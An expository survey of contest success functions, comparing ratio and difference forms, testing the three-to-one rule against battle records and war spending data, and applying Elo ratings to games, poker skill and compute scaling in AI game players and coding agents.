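The two forms are mathematically closer than the table suggests. The odds in the ratio form are (C1/C2)^m. Since the logarithm of a ratio is the difference between two logarithms, these odds equal exp(m(ln C1 − ln C2)), and the ratio form becomes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(ln C2 − ln C1)))

This is the difference form with the logarithm of strength in place of strength, and m in place of k. On a logarithmic scale, the steps from 10 to 20 and from 100 to 200 are both 0.69, while the step from 100 to 110 is only 0.095.

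In *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, Hwang (2009) concludes that choosing a form can be seen as choosing a unit for fighting effort, since nobody knows which unit is right. This also weakens Hirshleifer's argument about the larger battalions. If an army's growth is measured in percentages rather than in soldiers, the ratio form is also steepest when the two sides are equal, whatever the exponent.

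The choice between the two forms is only partly a choice of units, however. Once strength is a count of soldiers or dollars, the forms make different predictions, and we can in principle use battle outcomes to test which is better. Some measures also rule out one of the forms. Chess ratings, for example, have no natural zero, so only the difference between two ratings is meaningful, and a player rated 2,000 isn't twice as strong as one rated 1,000.

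### The assumptions behind each form

In 1996, Stergios Skaperdas showed which assumptions lead to each form. Hwang lists five assumptions that both forms share. Two are the basic requirements for any contest success function, and the third is that if two sides swap strengths, they also swap chances. The fourth, consistency, is that removing a contestant leaves the relative chances of the others unchanged. If A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, then without C the odds between A and B are still 50 to 30, so A wins 62.5% of the time. The fifth, independence from irrelevant alternatives, is that a contest between A and B doesn't depend on how strong C is.

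Together, these assumptions imply that each side has a score that rises with its strength, and that its chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all the scores. One more assumption then picks out a form:

- Scale invariance says that multiplying every side's strength by the same number changes nothing. Doubling a side's strength must then always multiply its score by the same factor, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 100 to 200. Only a power of strength behaves this way, and it gives the ratio form.
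- Translation invariance says that adding the same amount to every side's strength changes nothing. Ten extra units must then always multiply the score by the same factor. Only an exponential behaves this way, and it gives the difference form.

The proof shows which assumption each formula depends on, but not which assumption is true of wars or markets. *New contest success functions* (2014) derives the whole family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of scale and translation invariance, with both standard forms as special cases.

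The independence assumption is doubtful in international politics, where a strong third country can affect a war between two others by threatening to join it. The assumption that sides of equal strength have equal chances is easier to drop. Jia and Skaperdas multiply each side's score by a weight, so a defender with twice the attacker's weight wins two contests in three when the two sides are equally strong.

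### Where the luck comes from

Both forms can also be derived by assuming that each side's performance depends on its strength and its luck, and that the better performance wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, review the kinds of luck that produce each form.

If luck adds to strength and follows a bell curve, the chance of winning depends on the difference in strength through the normal distribution function Φ. If luck instead follows the extreme value distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, the result is exactly Hirshleifer's difference form. When luck varies more, the chance of winning rises more slowly with the lead in strength. With k at 0.04, each side's luck has a standard deviation of about 32 units, and a ten-unit lead gives a 60% chance of winning. Doubling the standard deviation halves k to 0.02 and lowers that chance to 55%.

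The ratio form results when luck multiplies strength. With three or more contestants, luck must follow an inverse exponential distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how much luck a given exponent implies. One measure is the ratio of a side's performance on a good day (the 75th percentile) to its performance on a bad day (the 25th percentile). This ratio is 4.8 at an exponent of 1, 2.2 at an exponent of 2, and 1.17 at an exponent of 10. Anyone who applies an exponent of 1 to a war between large armies is therefore assuming huge swings in how well each army fights.

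The ratio form assumes that luck grows in proportion to the forces, while the difference form assumes that it stays the same size. Under the difference form, a swing of 32 units could transform a skirmish but would hardly affect a battle between armies of 20,000 and 10,000. Liang and Zhong's argument that the fog of war thickens in larger engagements in effect supports the ratio form.

Research contests also lead to the ratio form. In a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, which Jia and colleagues describe, firms run independent experiments and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. If one firm runs 20 experiments and the other runs 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to produce the best idea, so the first firm wins 67% of the time. With 110 experiments against 100, it wins 52% of the time. The ratio form with an exponent of 1 gives the same figures, which hold whether good ideas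 are common or rare. The exponent would be 2 if doubling a firm's budget let it run four times as many experiments.

A race to be first gives the same result if each firm's daily chance of a breakthrough is proportional to its effort. A firm that puts in twice its rival's effort then finishes first two times out of three.

In these research contests, a lead in the quality of attempts can be worth far more than a lead in their number. Suppose two firms each run 100 experiments, the value of the results follows a bell curve, and one firm's results are on average one standard deviation better. That firm gets the best result about 95% of the time. If the two firms' experiments were equally good, it would need to run 19 times as many as its rival to have the same chance. The exponent of 1 therefore applies only to the amount of research a firm does, not to its quality.

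The ratio form can also arise from persuasion. In Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya's model of a trial, the judge's initial odds of guilt are multiplied by the ratio of the prosecution's evidence to the defense's. If the prosecution presents twice as much evidence as the defense, an undecided judge becomes 67% sure of guilt, and a judge who was already 80% sure becomes 89% sure. The starting belief therefore acts like the weights for attackers and defenders.

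As the role of luck shrinks to zero, both curves become a sudden step from 0 to 1 at equal strength. Hirshleifer pointed out that Lanchester's deterministic result is therefore the ratio form as m goes to infinity. An auction in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder wins the prize has the same step. Hwang thinks the comparison with Lanchester could be misleading, because the smooth equations only approximate a random process, and the approximation is poor when armies are small or closely matched.

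### Between a ratio and a difference

The difference form gives the same odds for 1,000 soldiers against 999 as for three against two. The standard objection is that the first fight should be much closer. Hirshleifer later acknowledged that this might look like "a fatal objection". In *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000), he still treated decisiveness as crucial to who wins, whichever formula expresses it.

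The ratio form has the opposite problem. It gives 2,000 soldiers against 1,000 the same odds as two against one, although bad luck is much more likely to ruin two soldiers than 2,000. Economists have nevertheless used it more often, partly because it is easier to work with in models where each side chooses its effort.

Hwang's answer is a formula with an extra parameter, ρ, that slides between the two forms:

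p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2^(1−ρ) − C1^(1−ρ)) / (1 − ρ)))

This function is the difference form when ρ is 0 and becomes the ratio form as ρ approaches 1. Hwang (2012), in *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war*, calls ρ the elasticity of augmentation. It describes how fast a lead must grow, as both armies grow, to give the same chance of winning. If two closely matched armies both become 100 times as large, the required lead stays the same when ρ is 0, becomes ten times as large when ρ is one half, and 100 times as large when ρ is 1.

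The table applies the formula to Hwang's own example, with k set so that two fighters beat one 67% of the time.

| Formula | 2 against 1 | 1,001 against 1,000 | 2,000 against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference form (ρ = 0) | 67% | 67% | over 99.99% |
| Hybrid (ρ = 1/2) | 67% | 50.7% | over 99.99% |
| Ratio form (ρ = 1) | 67% | 50.0% | 67% |

Only the middle row matches the common-sense view that one extra soldier among a thousand hardly matters but an extra thousand soldiers matter a great deal.

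The middle row also comes close to the random version of Lanchester's square law. With ρ at one half and k set to match that model's 83% for two fighters against one, Hwang's formula gives the larger side a 70% chance of winning at 21 against 19, 87% at 105 against 95 and 51.5% at 1,001 against 1,000. The random square law gives 71%, 89% and 51.5% for the same battles. The ratio form needed an exponent of about 9 for the first battle and 21 for the second, while Hwang's formula uses the same k for all three.

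The match arises because a ρ of one half means that total luck grows with the square root of the armies' size, as it does when casualties are independent. The more luck the units on each side share, the closer ρ comes to 1. Hwang also estimated ρ from seventeenth-century battles and got results close to the ratio form.

Cubel and Sanchez-Pages (2016), in *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions*, object to the consistency assumption because it implies that a team with no chance of winning a tournament also has no chance in a single match against another team in it, and sport has many counterexamples. In their alternative, the log odds of a match equal the difference between the two teams' chances of winning the whole tournament. Oddly, this means that a team with a 90% chance of winning the tournament would beat a team with almost no chance only 71% of the time. In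 reply to a similar objection, Cubel and Sanchez-Pages say that a much weaker team would have exactly zero chance of winning the tournament, a case their rule doesn't cover.

Their formula also allows certain victories, which neither standard form does when both sides have some strength. With two sides and strength on a logarithmic scale, it is

p = 1/2 + (β/2) × ln(C1/C2)

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 counting as 1. The parameter β plays the part of the decisiveness exponent. Although the formula subtracts one side's logarithm from the other's, it gives the same chance whenever the ratio of strengths is the same. That disproves the common belief that a difference-form function can't be scale invariant.

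If β is set so that a side with a 2:1 advantage has a 67% chance of winning, each further doubling of the ratio adds about 17 percentage points, and victory is certain at 8:1. The ratio form with an exponent of 1 gives 89% at 8:1. At 110 against 100, both formulas give 52%, so the choice between them matters only when the gap is large.

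## The three-to-one rule and what battle records show

Theory can supply a formula for the chance of winning, but its exponent has to be estimated from records of real contests. For land battles, soldiers have long relied on a simpler guide, the three-to-one rule, by which an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. The rule gives a break-even point, the force ratio at which an attack is as likely to fail as to succeed, but not how quickly the odds change on either side of it.

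The yardstick formula can include both. If r is the attacker's numbers divided by the defender's, b is the break-even ratio and m is the decisiveness exponent, then

odds that the attacker wins = (r / b)^m

If the break-even ratio is 3, an attacker with twice the defender's numbers wins 40% of the time when the exponent is 1, but less than 2% of the time when it is 10. An analysis of battle records therefore has to estimate both the break-even ratio and how steeply the attacker's probability of winning rises around it.

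### Three rules under one name

The oldest version of the three-to-one rule is planning advice that may date from the American Civil War. In 2014 the US Army turned it into a historical claim, writing in its manual FM 6-0 that defenders have "over a 50 percent probability" of defeating an attacker about three times as strong.

The advice to wait for a three-to-one advantage could be sound even if the claim is false. If the break-even force ratio and the exponent are both 1, an attacker with that advantage wins 75% of the time, which a cautious commander might reasonably want.

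Another version of the rule concerns losses. The Dupuy Institute, an American research group that continues the historian Trevor Dupuy's statistical work on battles, collected at least three incompatible forms that analysts have given it. For example, suppose 30,000 attackers face 10,000 defenders, and the defenders lose 1,000 men.

- In RAND's form (1992), both sides lose the same percentage when the defenders have prepared positions in mixed terrain, so the attackers lose 3,000.
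- In the Army's 1967 manual for umpires of military exercises, armoured forces lose equal numbers at three to one, so the attackers lose 1,000.
- In the 1958 edition, losses are inversely proportional to combat power. If combat power matches numbers here, the attackers lose about 333.

Under Lanchester's square law, RAND's form of the rule means each defending unit is nine times as effective as an attacking one. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, started from that assumption and asked what it implied for a whole theatre, with fighting in many sectors at once.

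The force ratio an attacker needs across a whole theatre depends on how freely it can concentrate. Suppose 100 defending units are spread evenly over ten sectors and the attacker has 150. The attacker can put 30 units into each of three sectors, outnumbering the defenders there three to one, and use the other 60 for feints that keep the remaining defenders in place. Davis found that the break-even ratio for a theatre with several corps would typically be about 1.5 to 1, even if the three-to-one rule held in every sector. In mobile fighting, where the defender has no special advantage, an attacker could break even while slightly outnumbered, at 0.8 or 0.9 to 1.

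The versions of the three-to-one rule that predict losses fit the historical record poorly. The Dupuy Institute plotted force ratios against exchange ratios for 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 and 628 engagements from 1904 to 1991. Only one case in each set came close to RAND's prediction of equal percentage losses at three to one, and neither set supported the Army's two versions.

*Finding the Important Factors in Battle Outcomes* (Yigit, 2000) used a database of 660 battles and found that attackers almost always lost a smaller percentage of their troops than defenders did. Most attackers have less than a three-to-one advantage, so RAND's form would predict the opposite.

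Military training has nevertheless relied on these rules. According to the Dupuy Institute, the US Army War College trained colonels with a computer model that based its loss calculations on a version of the three-to-one rule. Officers who practise on such a model may learn to wait for odds they don't need. The developers of another training model, for the US Joint Staff, used the three-to-one rule as one test of whether their results were realistic.

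### The argument over NATO's defences

In the 1980s the rule became important to a political argument among American analysts about whether NATO could stop a Soviet attack. The Warsaw Pact had more troops in Europe than NATO. The political scientist John Mearsheimer, who argued in 1982 that the Soviets couldn't win quickly in central Europe, relied on the three-to-one rule. If the rule was right, NATO could be heavily outnumbered at the point of attack and still hold.

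Joshua Epstein attacked that reliance in the journal *International Security* and proposed his own dynamic model. He cited Dupuy's research, which had found no historical support for the rule. Mearsheimer replied by questioning Dupuy's data and conclusions. Dupuy defended both in *Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule* in the summer of 1989, and the editors then closed the exchange. The Soviet Union collapsed soon afterwards, and most analysts lost interest.

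Part of the disagreement was about whether anyone can judge military power by counting forces, without following the course of a campaign. Davis's later calculation suggests that both sides were partly right. A defender could need only one unit for every three attacking units to hold a given sector, and still lose the theatre to an enemy whose overall advantage is much smaller than three to one. That danger is greatest for a defender that has to hold a fixed line, as NATO planned to do, because it can't withdraw, regroup and fight again somewhere better.

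### Who won at each force ratio

The Dupuy Institute has since published much larger tables of results. Its main set covers 672 engagements between forces of roughly division size from 1904 to 1991, 576 of them from the Second World War. The set includes some attacks in which a large force sent only a battalion to probe the enemy's defences, so the Institute also published a version with 102 limited attacks removed. The Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* gives the same kind of figures for earlier battles.

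The exponents in the table below come from applying the yardstick formula to the middle of each range of force ratios in the main set, with the break-even point at equal numbers. Some ranges are slightly rounded.

| Attackers per defender | Attackers won, 1904–1991 | Implied exponent | Attackers won, limited attacks removed | Attackers won, 1600–1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% of 77 | 1.1 | 52% of 62 | 54% of 81 |
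| 1.00–1.49 | 55% of 150 | 0.9 | 62% of 133 | 56% of 71 |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% of 123 | 0.7 | 66% of 108 | 63% of 38 |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% of 56 | 1.1 | 80% of 49 | 50% of 16 |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% of 53 | 1.6 | 83% of 48 | 57% of 7 |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% of 48 | 0.7 | 70% of 40 | 100% of 5 |
| 3.50–3.99 | 77% of 30 | 0.9 | 76% of 29 | 0% of 2 |
| 4.00–5.99 | 65% of 66 | 0.4 | 73% of 55 | 75% of 4 |

The Army's claim is wrong for the twentieth century. In the 101 engagements with a force ratio between 2.5 and 3.5, attackers won about 76% of the time. The other 24% includes draws as well as defeats, which strengthens the case against the manual. Among the Institute's engagements from the First World War and other early conflicts, three had a force ratio of about three to one. The attackers won one and drew two, gaining ground in both draws.

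A single curve fitted to all the rows of the main set, including a few at more extreme ratios, has a break-even ratio close to 1 and an exponent of about 0.9. With an exponent that low, an attacker with 10% more troops than the defender wins about 52% of the time, and an attacker needs roughly a 12-to-1 advantage for a 90% chance of winning.

Attackers did slightly worse above three to one than just below it. The dip remains when limited attacks are excluded, so they don't fully explain it. It could be chance, since a fall from 83% to 69% isn't very surprising with about 50 engagements in each range. It could also arise because commanders send their largest forces against the strongest positions. The advantage of numbers is clear enough at the highest ratios, where attackers won all 22 engagements above eight to one.

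In the older battles, numbers hardly seem to matter. A curve fitted to all 243 has an exponent of about 0.2, too close to zero to rule out that numbers had no effect. Attackers with less than half the defender's numbers won seven battles out of 13. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian military theorist, could think of only two clear victories in modern Europe over an opponent about twice as strong or more, Leuthen and Rossbach, both won by Frederick the Great. But the database also includes battles outside Europe, battles after Clausewitz's death, and battles against armies without regular training.

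The American Civil War gives a cleaner comparison, because the two armies had similar weapons and doctrine, and most senior officers had trained at the same academy. In the 49 battles in the Institute's database, attackers won 36% of the time at force ratios between 1 and 1.5. The fitted break-even ratio, at which attackers win half the time, is about 2.2, which is closer to the Army's claim than in any of the other records. The fitted exponent is about 1.7, but with so few battles the true value could easily be 1.

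### Why the curve looks so flat

An exponent near 1 is far below what the attrition models imply. For forces of about 14,000 troops, typical of the Second World War data, the random version of Lanchester's square law gives an exponent of about 240. Real commanders seem to face far more uncertainty than independent casualties could produce, but the exponent is also low partly because of how the records are made.

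Attackers usually choose when to attack, and an outnumbered army seldom attacks without some other advantage, such as better training, higher morale or surprise. The outnumbered attackers in the records are therefore better than average, and their victories make numbers look less important than they are. Badly outnumbered defenders may also retreat before a battle, which keeps those cases out of the records.

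The defenders' victories in the older set fit this explanation. At force ratios between 2.5 and 3.5, defenders won only three of 12 battles. They beat a Mexican army at Buena Vista in 1847, a Russian army at Inkerman in 1854 and a French army at Belfort in 1871. The Institute suggests that the defenders in all three had better training, more experience and greater overall effectiveness.

A force ratio also ignores differences in soldiers' quality. The Institute's tables for 1943 show how much those differences can matter. They cover 73 engagements between German and Soviet forces around Kharkov and Kursk, in groups of five to 21.

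| Attackers per defender | German attacks that succeeded | Soviet attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 or fewer | 80% | 30% |
| About 1.2 to 1.9 | 94% | 50% |
| About 1.9 or more | 100% | 56% |

German forces attacking with roughly equal numbers did better than Soviet forces attacking at two or nearly three to one. The Dupuy Institute concludes that German divisions were two or three times as good as Soviet ones at the time. It reports similar differences between Israeli and Arab armies, and a much smaller one between the Germans and the Western Allies in Italy.

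Combining data from armies of different quality flattens the curve relating force ratio to the chance of winning. Suppose the true exponent is 3, but half of all attackers are twice as good as their opponents and the other half are half as good. At a force ratio of 2, the good attackers have a strength ratio of 4 and win 98% of the time, while the bad ones have a strength ratio of 1 and win 50%, for an overall win rate of 74%. An analyst who knew only the troop numbers would calculate an exponent of about 1.5, half the true value.

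If differences in quality between armies are hiding a steeper curve, it should appear when the same few armies fight repeatedly. The Institute's 116 engagements between the Western Allies and Germany in 1944 allow this test, and the Institute considers the two sides about equally competent. All five attacks made with roughly equal or inferior numbers failed. Attackers succeeded in 79% of engagements at force ratios between about 1.2 and 1.9, in 90% between about 2 and 2.6, and in all 42 above 2.7. The two middle groups imply exponents of about 3.2 and 2.7.

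This higher figure warrants some caution. The Allies controlled the air during many of these attacks, so when they outnumbered the defenders they may also have had other advantages. In the group with the highest odds, the Institute also counted an advance as a victory, although its larger table lists some attacks that gained ground as draws.

Still, an exponent of about 3 would be easier to reconcile with Lanchester. Under the square law, it would mean that everything except numbers (quality, terrain, surprise and shared luck) typically shifts the two sides' relative effectiveness by a factor of about three from one battle to the next. The Institute found a similar gap between German and Soviet divisions. An exponent of 0.9 would require a shift by a factor of about 35.

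### Hwang's estimates

Hwang, whose formula can vary between the ratio form and the difference form, also fitted all three to battle data. The main data cover 315 European battles of the seventeenth century and record the number of troops on each side and the winner. Hwang chose at random which army to treat as the first side, so there was no need to decide who was attacking. Hwang also adjusted for which armies fought and in which war, which removes some of the differences in quality between armies.

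The ratio form fitted better than the difference form, the other standard formula, with an exponent of 0.70 and a margin of error of about 0.24. On that estimate, an army with twice its enemy's numbers wins 62% of the time. In the difference form, each extra 10,000 soldiers multiplies an army's odds by about 1.2. The recorded results are about 300,000 times as probable under the fitted ratio curve as under the fitted difference curve. The two forms are much closer in how often they pick the winner, with the ratio form correct in 68% of battles and the difference form in 65%.

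For the sliding formula, Hwang estimated ρ, the elasticity of augmentation, at 1.13 with a standard error of 0.22. The pure ratio form, with a ρ of 1, is within one standard error of that estimate. A ρ of one half, which would match a battle in which every casualty is independent, is nearly three standard errors away. The outcomes of seventeenth-century battles therefore did not become much more predictable as armies grew, as one would expect if most of the luck affected a whole army at once rather than each soldier separately.

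Hwang's result for the Second World War is very different. From 188 observations in Dupuy's data, the exponent for the ratio form is 3.42, and the formula identifies the winner 84% of the time. With that exponent, a 10% edge gives a 58% chance of winning and a two-to-one edge gives 91%.

Hwang interpreted this to mean that being slightly stronger was a tremendous advantage in the Second World War but not in the seventeenth century. However, the two estimates use different measures of strength. The Second World War figures are ratios of combat power, Dupuy's measure, which adjusts the size of each force for weapons, terrain and other circumstances. A better measure of strength should produce a steeper curve even if warfare hasn't changed. Historians also scored those circumstances after the battles, when they knew who had won, which may have made the measure look more accurate than it would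 have been beforehand.

### Advantage measured from the losses

Helmbold and Khan (1986), analysts at the US Army's Concepts Analysis Agency, tried another way to capture everything that a count of soldiers leaves out. In *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)*, they analysed 601 battles compiled by Dupuy's earlier research organisation. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to wins and losses, to relate the attacker's chance of winning to a measure they called advantage.

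The measure uses the same square-law arithmetic that gave the quality ratio at Omdurman, but it needs only the percentage of its force that each side lost:

strength ratio = (1 − d²) / (1 − a²)

Here a and d are the fractions of the attacking and defending forces that survive. If the attacker loses 10% of its troops and the defender loses 20%, the attacker was about 1.9 times as strong. Like the Omdurman ratio, this figure reflects everything that affected the losses, but it also includes the number of troops on each side.

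A commander can't use this curve to decide whether to attack, because nobody knows the losses until the battle is over. Heavy losses can also be a result of defeat as well as a cause, since an army that breaks and runs loses many more men as it flees or surrenders. The Dupuy Institute makes a related point about its own scattered casualty data, arguing that the force ratio is one of several things that determine the outcome, and that the outcome then helps to determine the losses.

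Even with this hindsight, no single curve worked for every period. Helmbold and Khan fitted their main curve to 427 battles outside the Second World War, because that war's battles followed a different pattern. They also fitted a curve to the force ratio alone, which a commander can at least estimate in advance. Their data contained typing mistakes, gaps and vague categories, and lacked figures for how many troops remained partway through a battle.

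Yigit's thesis returned to the plain force ratio, using a later version of the data. Yigit grouped 552 of the battles into 17 campaigns and found that the attacker's chance of winning generally rose with its numerical advantage. He describes the ratio as useful for planning campaigns but "more probabilistic than deterministic" as a forecast of who will win a battle.

### From battles to disputes and wars

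Countries are harder to compare than armies on a battlefield. Political scientists usually compare them by the capability ratio, which combines figures such as troops, military spending, industrial output and population into one measure of relative power. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well the ratio predicts the results of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. They found its predictions "barely better than random guessing".

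They then used machine learning to build a new score, Dispute Outcome Expectations, from the same underlying data. It improved on guessing by about ten times as much as the standard ratio did, so the data contained useful information that the ratio had lost by combining its components badly. When they substituted the new score into 18 earlier studies that controlled for power, the models usually fit better. The standard ratio's improvement on guessing was very small, however, so one ten times as large can still leave a great deal unexplained. A country's resources also don't show how much of them it will commit to a particular dispute.

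Military spending also predicts victory only weakly. *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) combines records of armed conflicts since 1948 with data on military budgets. Countries in the sample won 61% of the conflicts that had a clear victor. A 12% increase in military spending, about the average year-to-year change, was associated with a 0.52% relative increase in the chance of winning, from 61% to about 61.3%. Doubling the budget would add about two percentage points.

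In the yardstick formula, that corresponds to an exponent of only about 0.12. This exponent isn't directly comparable with those for battles, because Benmelech and Monteiro measured a country's own spending rather than its spending relative to its enemy's. Many of the enemies were rebel groups with no published budget. The estimate comes from 193 observations, and spending accounts for 3% of the variation in who won.

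Benmelech and Monteiro think the true effect is probably larger. When a country spends enough to deter its enemies, the wars it would have won are missing from the data. If its rivals respond by spending more, its advantage disappears before the fighting starts. Only about 30% of the conflicts had a clear victor, so the figures also leave out most of the wars that ended in a settlement or died down.

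Spending was more clearly linked to battle deaths. The same 12% increase was associated with 3.4% fewer deaths for the country that spent the money, although conflicts with higher combined spending were deadlier overall.

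## Elo ratings and win probabilities in games

Players of a game, unlike armies, meet repeatedly under fixed rules, so a rating system can estimate each player's strength and how often a given gap in strength leads to a win. The best-known system is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess.

### From strengths to ratings

Elo ratings rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each player a strength, written γ. When players A and B meet, A's expected score is

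E = γA / (γA + γB)

A player three times as strong as an opponent is expected to score 75%. This is the ratio form with an exponent of 1. Strength here is whatever number best fits the players' results, rather than a count of soldiers or dollars, so the exponent of 1 is a choice of unit and not an empirical finding about chess.

An Elo rating puts that strength on a logarithmic scale. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the conversion as

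R = 400 × log10(γ)

so γ equals 10^(R/400). Substituting this into the first formula, and dividing the top and bottom by A's strength, gives the Elo formula:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

| Rating gap | Strength ratio | Stronger player's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.33 | 57% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |

Elo rating gaps add, and the corresponding strength ratios multiply. If A is rated 100 points above B and B is rated 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should score 76% against C. This prediction can fail when A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, but C tends to beat A.

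A draw counts as half a win, so the expected score equals the probability of winning only in games without draws. A score of 64% over 100 games could mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. The same rating gap can therefore correspond to a risk of defeat anywhere from 0% to 36%.

Ratings change after each game:

new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

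If k is 20, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 7 points for a win and drops about 13 for a loss. With a larger k, ratings follow a player's improvement more quickly but also jump after lucky results.

A rating summarises past results against particular opponents, under particular rules and time limits. It can be used to predict the results of similar games, but it doesn't measure general ability. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal reports a rating of 1,200 at blitz (fast chess) and 1,600 at a slower speed on the same website. An online calculator converted these to about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation.

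Win probabilities for very large rating gaps are mostly extrapolated. The chess program Stockfish 14 has an estimated rating of 3,549, which gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning. titotal thought the real chance was probably much lower and would depend on stumbling on a bug in the program.

### Games of skill and games of luck

In a game that depends mostly on luck, even the best players win little more than half the time, so players' ratings stay close together. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, used the spread of ratings to measure how much skill matters. They calculated ratings from millions of results, choosing for each game the k that gave the best predictions, and kept only players with at least 25 matches.

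The table gives the standard deviation of the ratings, the expected score of a player one standard deviation better than the opponent, and the expected score of a player at the 99th percentile against one at the 1st. The last column shows how many matches the player one standard deviation better must play to have a 75% chance of winning more than half.

| Game | Spread of ratings | One standard deviation better | 99th percentile against 1st | Matches needed |
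|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 99.3% | 3 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 69% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 67% | 105 |

Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three in four chess results with coin flips to make the spread of chess ratings as narrow as that of poker ratings. If one standard deviation represents the same ratio of underlying skill in both games, the decisiveness exponent is about 7.5 times as high in chess as in poker.

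That comparison depends partly on who plays. The tennis data cover only professional tournaments, and adding weekend players would widen the spread without changing the game. The poker data come from online tournaments with a $3.50 entry fee, which may attract a narrower range of players than chess tournaments do. A small spread can therefore mean that luck matters a great deal or that the players are similar.

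Even so, some people make a living from poker. They play many matches, often several at once, and look for weak opponents. The average two-player poker match in the data pairs players 1.32 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.66 in chess.

### What extra computing power buys

Researchers can estimate an exponent for computing power because programmers know how much of it they used to train a program. Chess players have no similar measure of the skill they put into a game.

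Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how Elo ratings changed with training compute in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself. Between random and perfect play, ratings rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute.

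Jones summarised this as needing about twice an opponent's compute to win two-thirds of the time. The fitted slope is slightly steeper. At 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, doubling compute adds 150 points, which gives a 70% chance of winning. A two-thirds chance requires about 1.74 times as much compute.

The decisiveness exponent is the slope divided by 400. The Hex result gives an exponent of 1.25, or about 1.3 by Neumann and Gros's calculation. Jones compared Hex to a toy contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to their compute and the highest number wins. That contest has an exponent of exactly 1, like the research contests described earlier. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent result in Elo terms in *When Agents Slow Down*. Keeping the best of several independent attempts gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in attempts, whatever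 the task.

Neumann and Gros found a lower exponent, 0.55, when they trained AlphaZero programs for two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They couldn't explain the difference from Hex, but suggested that the games or the network design might be responsible.

| Contest | Exponent for compute | 10% more compute | Twice as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.25 | 53% | 70% | 95% |
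| Best of independent attempts | 1 | 52% | 67% | 91% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 51% | 59% | 78% |

A small lead in compute therefore gives very little advantage in these games. A rival can also make up for less training by letting its program search longer during play. In Hex, a tenfold increase in training compute reduced the compute needed during play by a factor of about fifteen, until the program was examining as few positions as it could.

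These slopes apply only over a limited range, because more compute no longer helps once both programs play almost perfectly. For each cell added to the Hex board's width, the compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold and the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 points. The slope stayed about the same, so a given ratio of compute produced about the same rating difference even though the more complicated game allowed larger differences in skill.

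More resources can even make a program worse. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that in checkers and Oware, an African board game, playing strength rose with network size and then fell. The largest networks became better at judging late positions but worse at judging early ones, which mattered more. In Oware, networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not what limited playing strength.

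Researchers now use Elo ratings for tasks without an opponent. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) compares programs' scores on single-player tasks as if they had played matches, and fits a straight line between rating and the logarithm of compute. Liu and colleagues similarly compared four AI coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on 14 open-ended problems. The agents could keep improving their solutions until they had used 100 million tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes).

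Liu and colleagues found that several agents at first gained more than 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. With all problems combined, however, every agent gained less than that at the largest budgets, where starting again used tokens better than continuing. On one packing problem, dividing 100 million tokens among three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to an 82% win rate. In one programming contest, the ten best human contestants kept improving for days and overtook both agents they were compared with. Newer models have since replaced those the agents used.

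The value of a lead also depends on whether the opponent is improving. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that Bradley-Terry strength can grow without limit, while a win rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose one chess program is 1,000 times as strong as the human world champion and another is 10,000 times as strong. They score almost the same against the champion, 99.9% and 99.99%, but the stronger program scores 91% against the weaker one. Similarly, a country that trails in AI might gain any particular dangerous capability soon after the leader does, but still lose most direct contests between them.

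### Skill against material in chess

Chess players traditionally make an uneven game fair by having the stronger player start with fewer pieces. These handicap games measure how much material a given skill advantage can overcome. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so each side normally starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

titotal tried this against Stockfish at full strength, with a rating gap of about 2,450 points. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won or drew about 50 games before titotal finally beat it.

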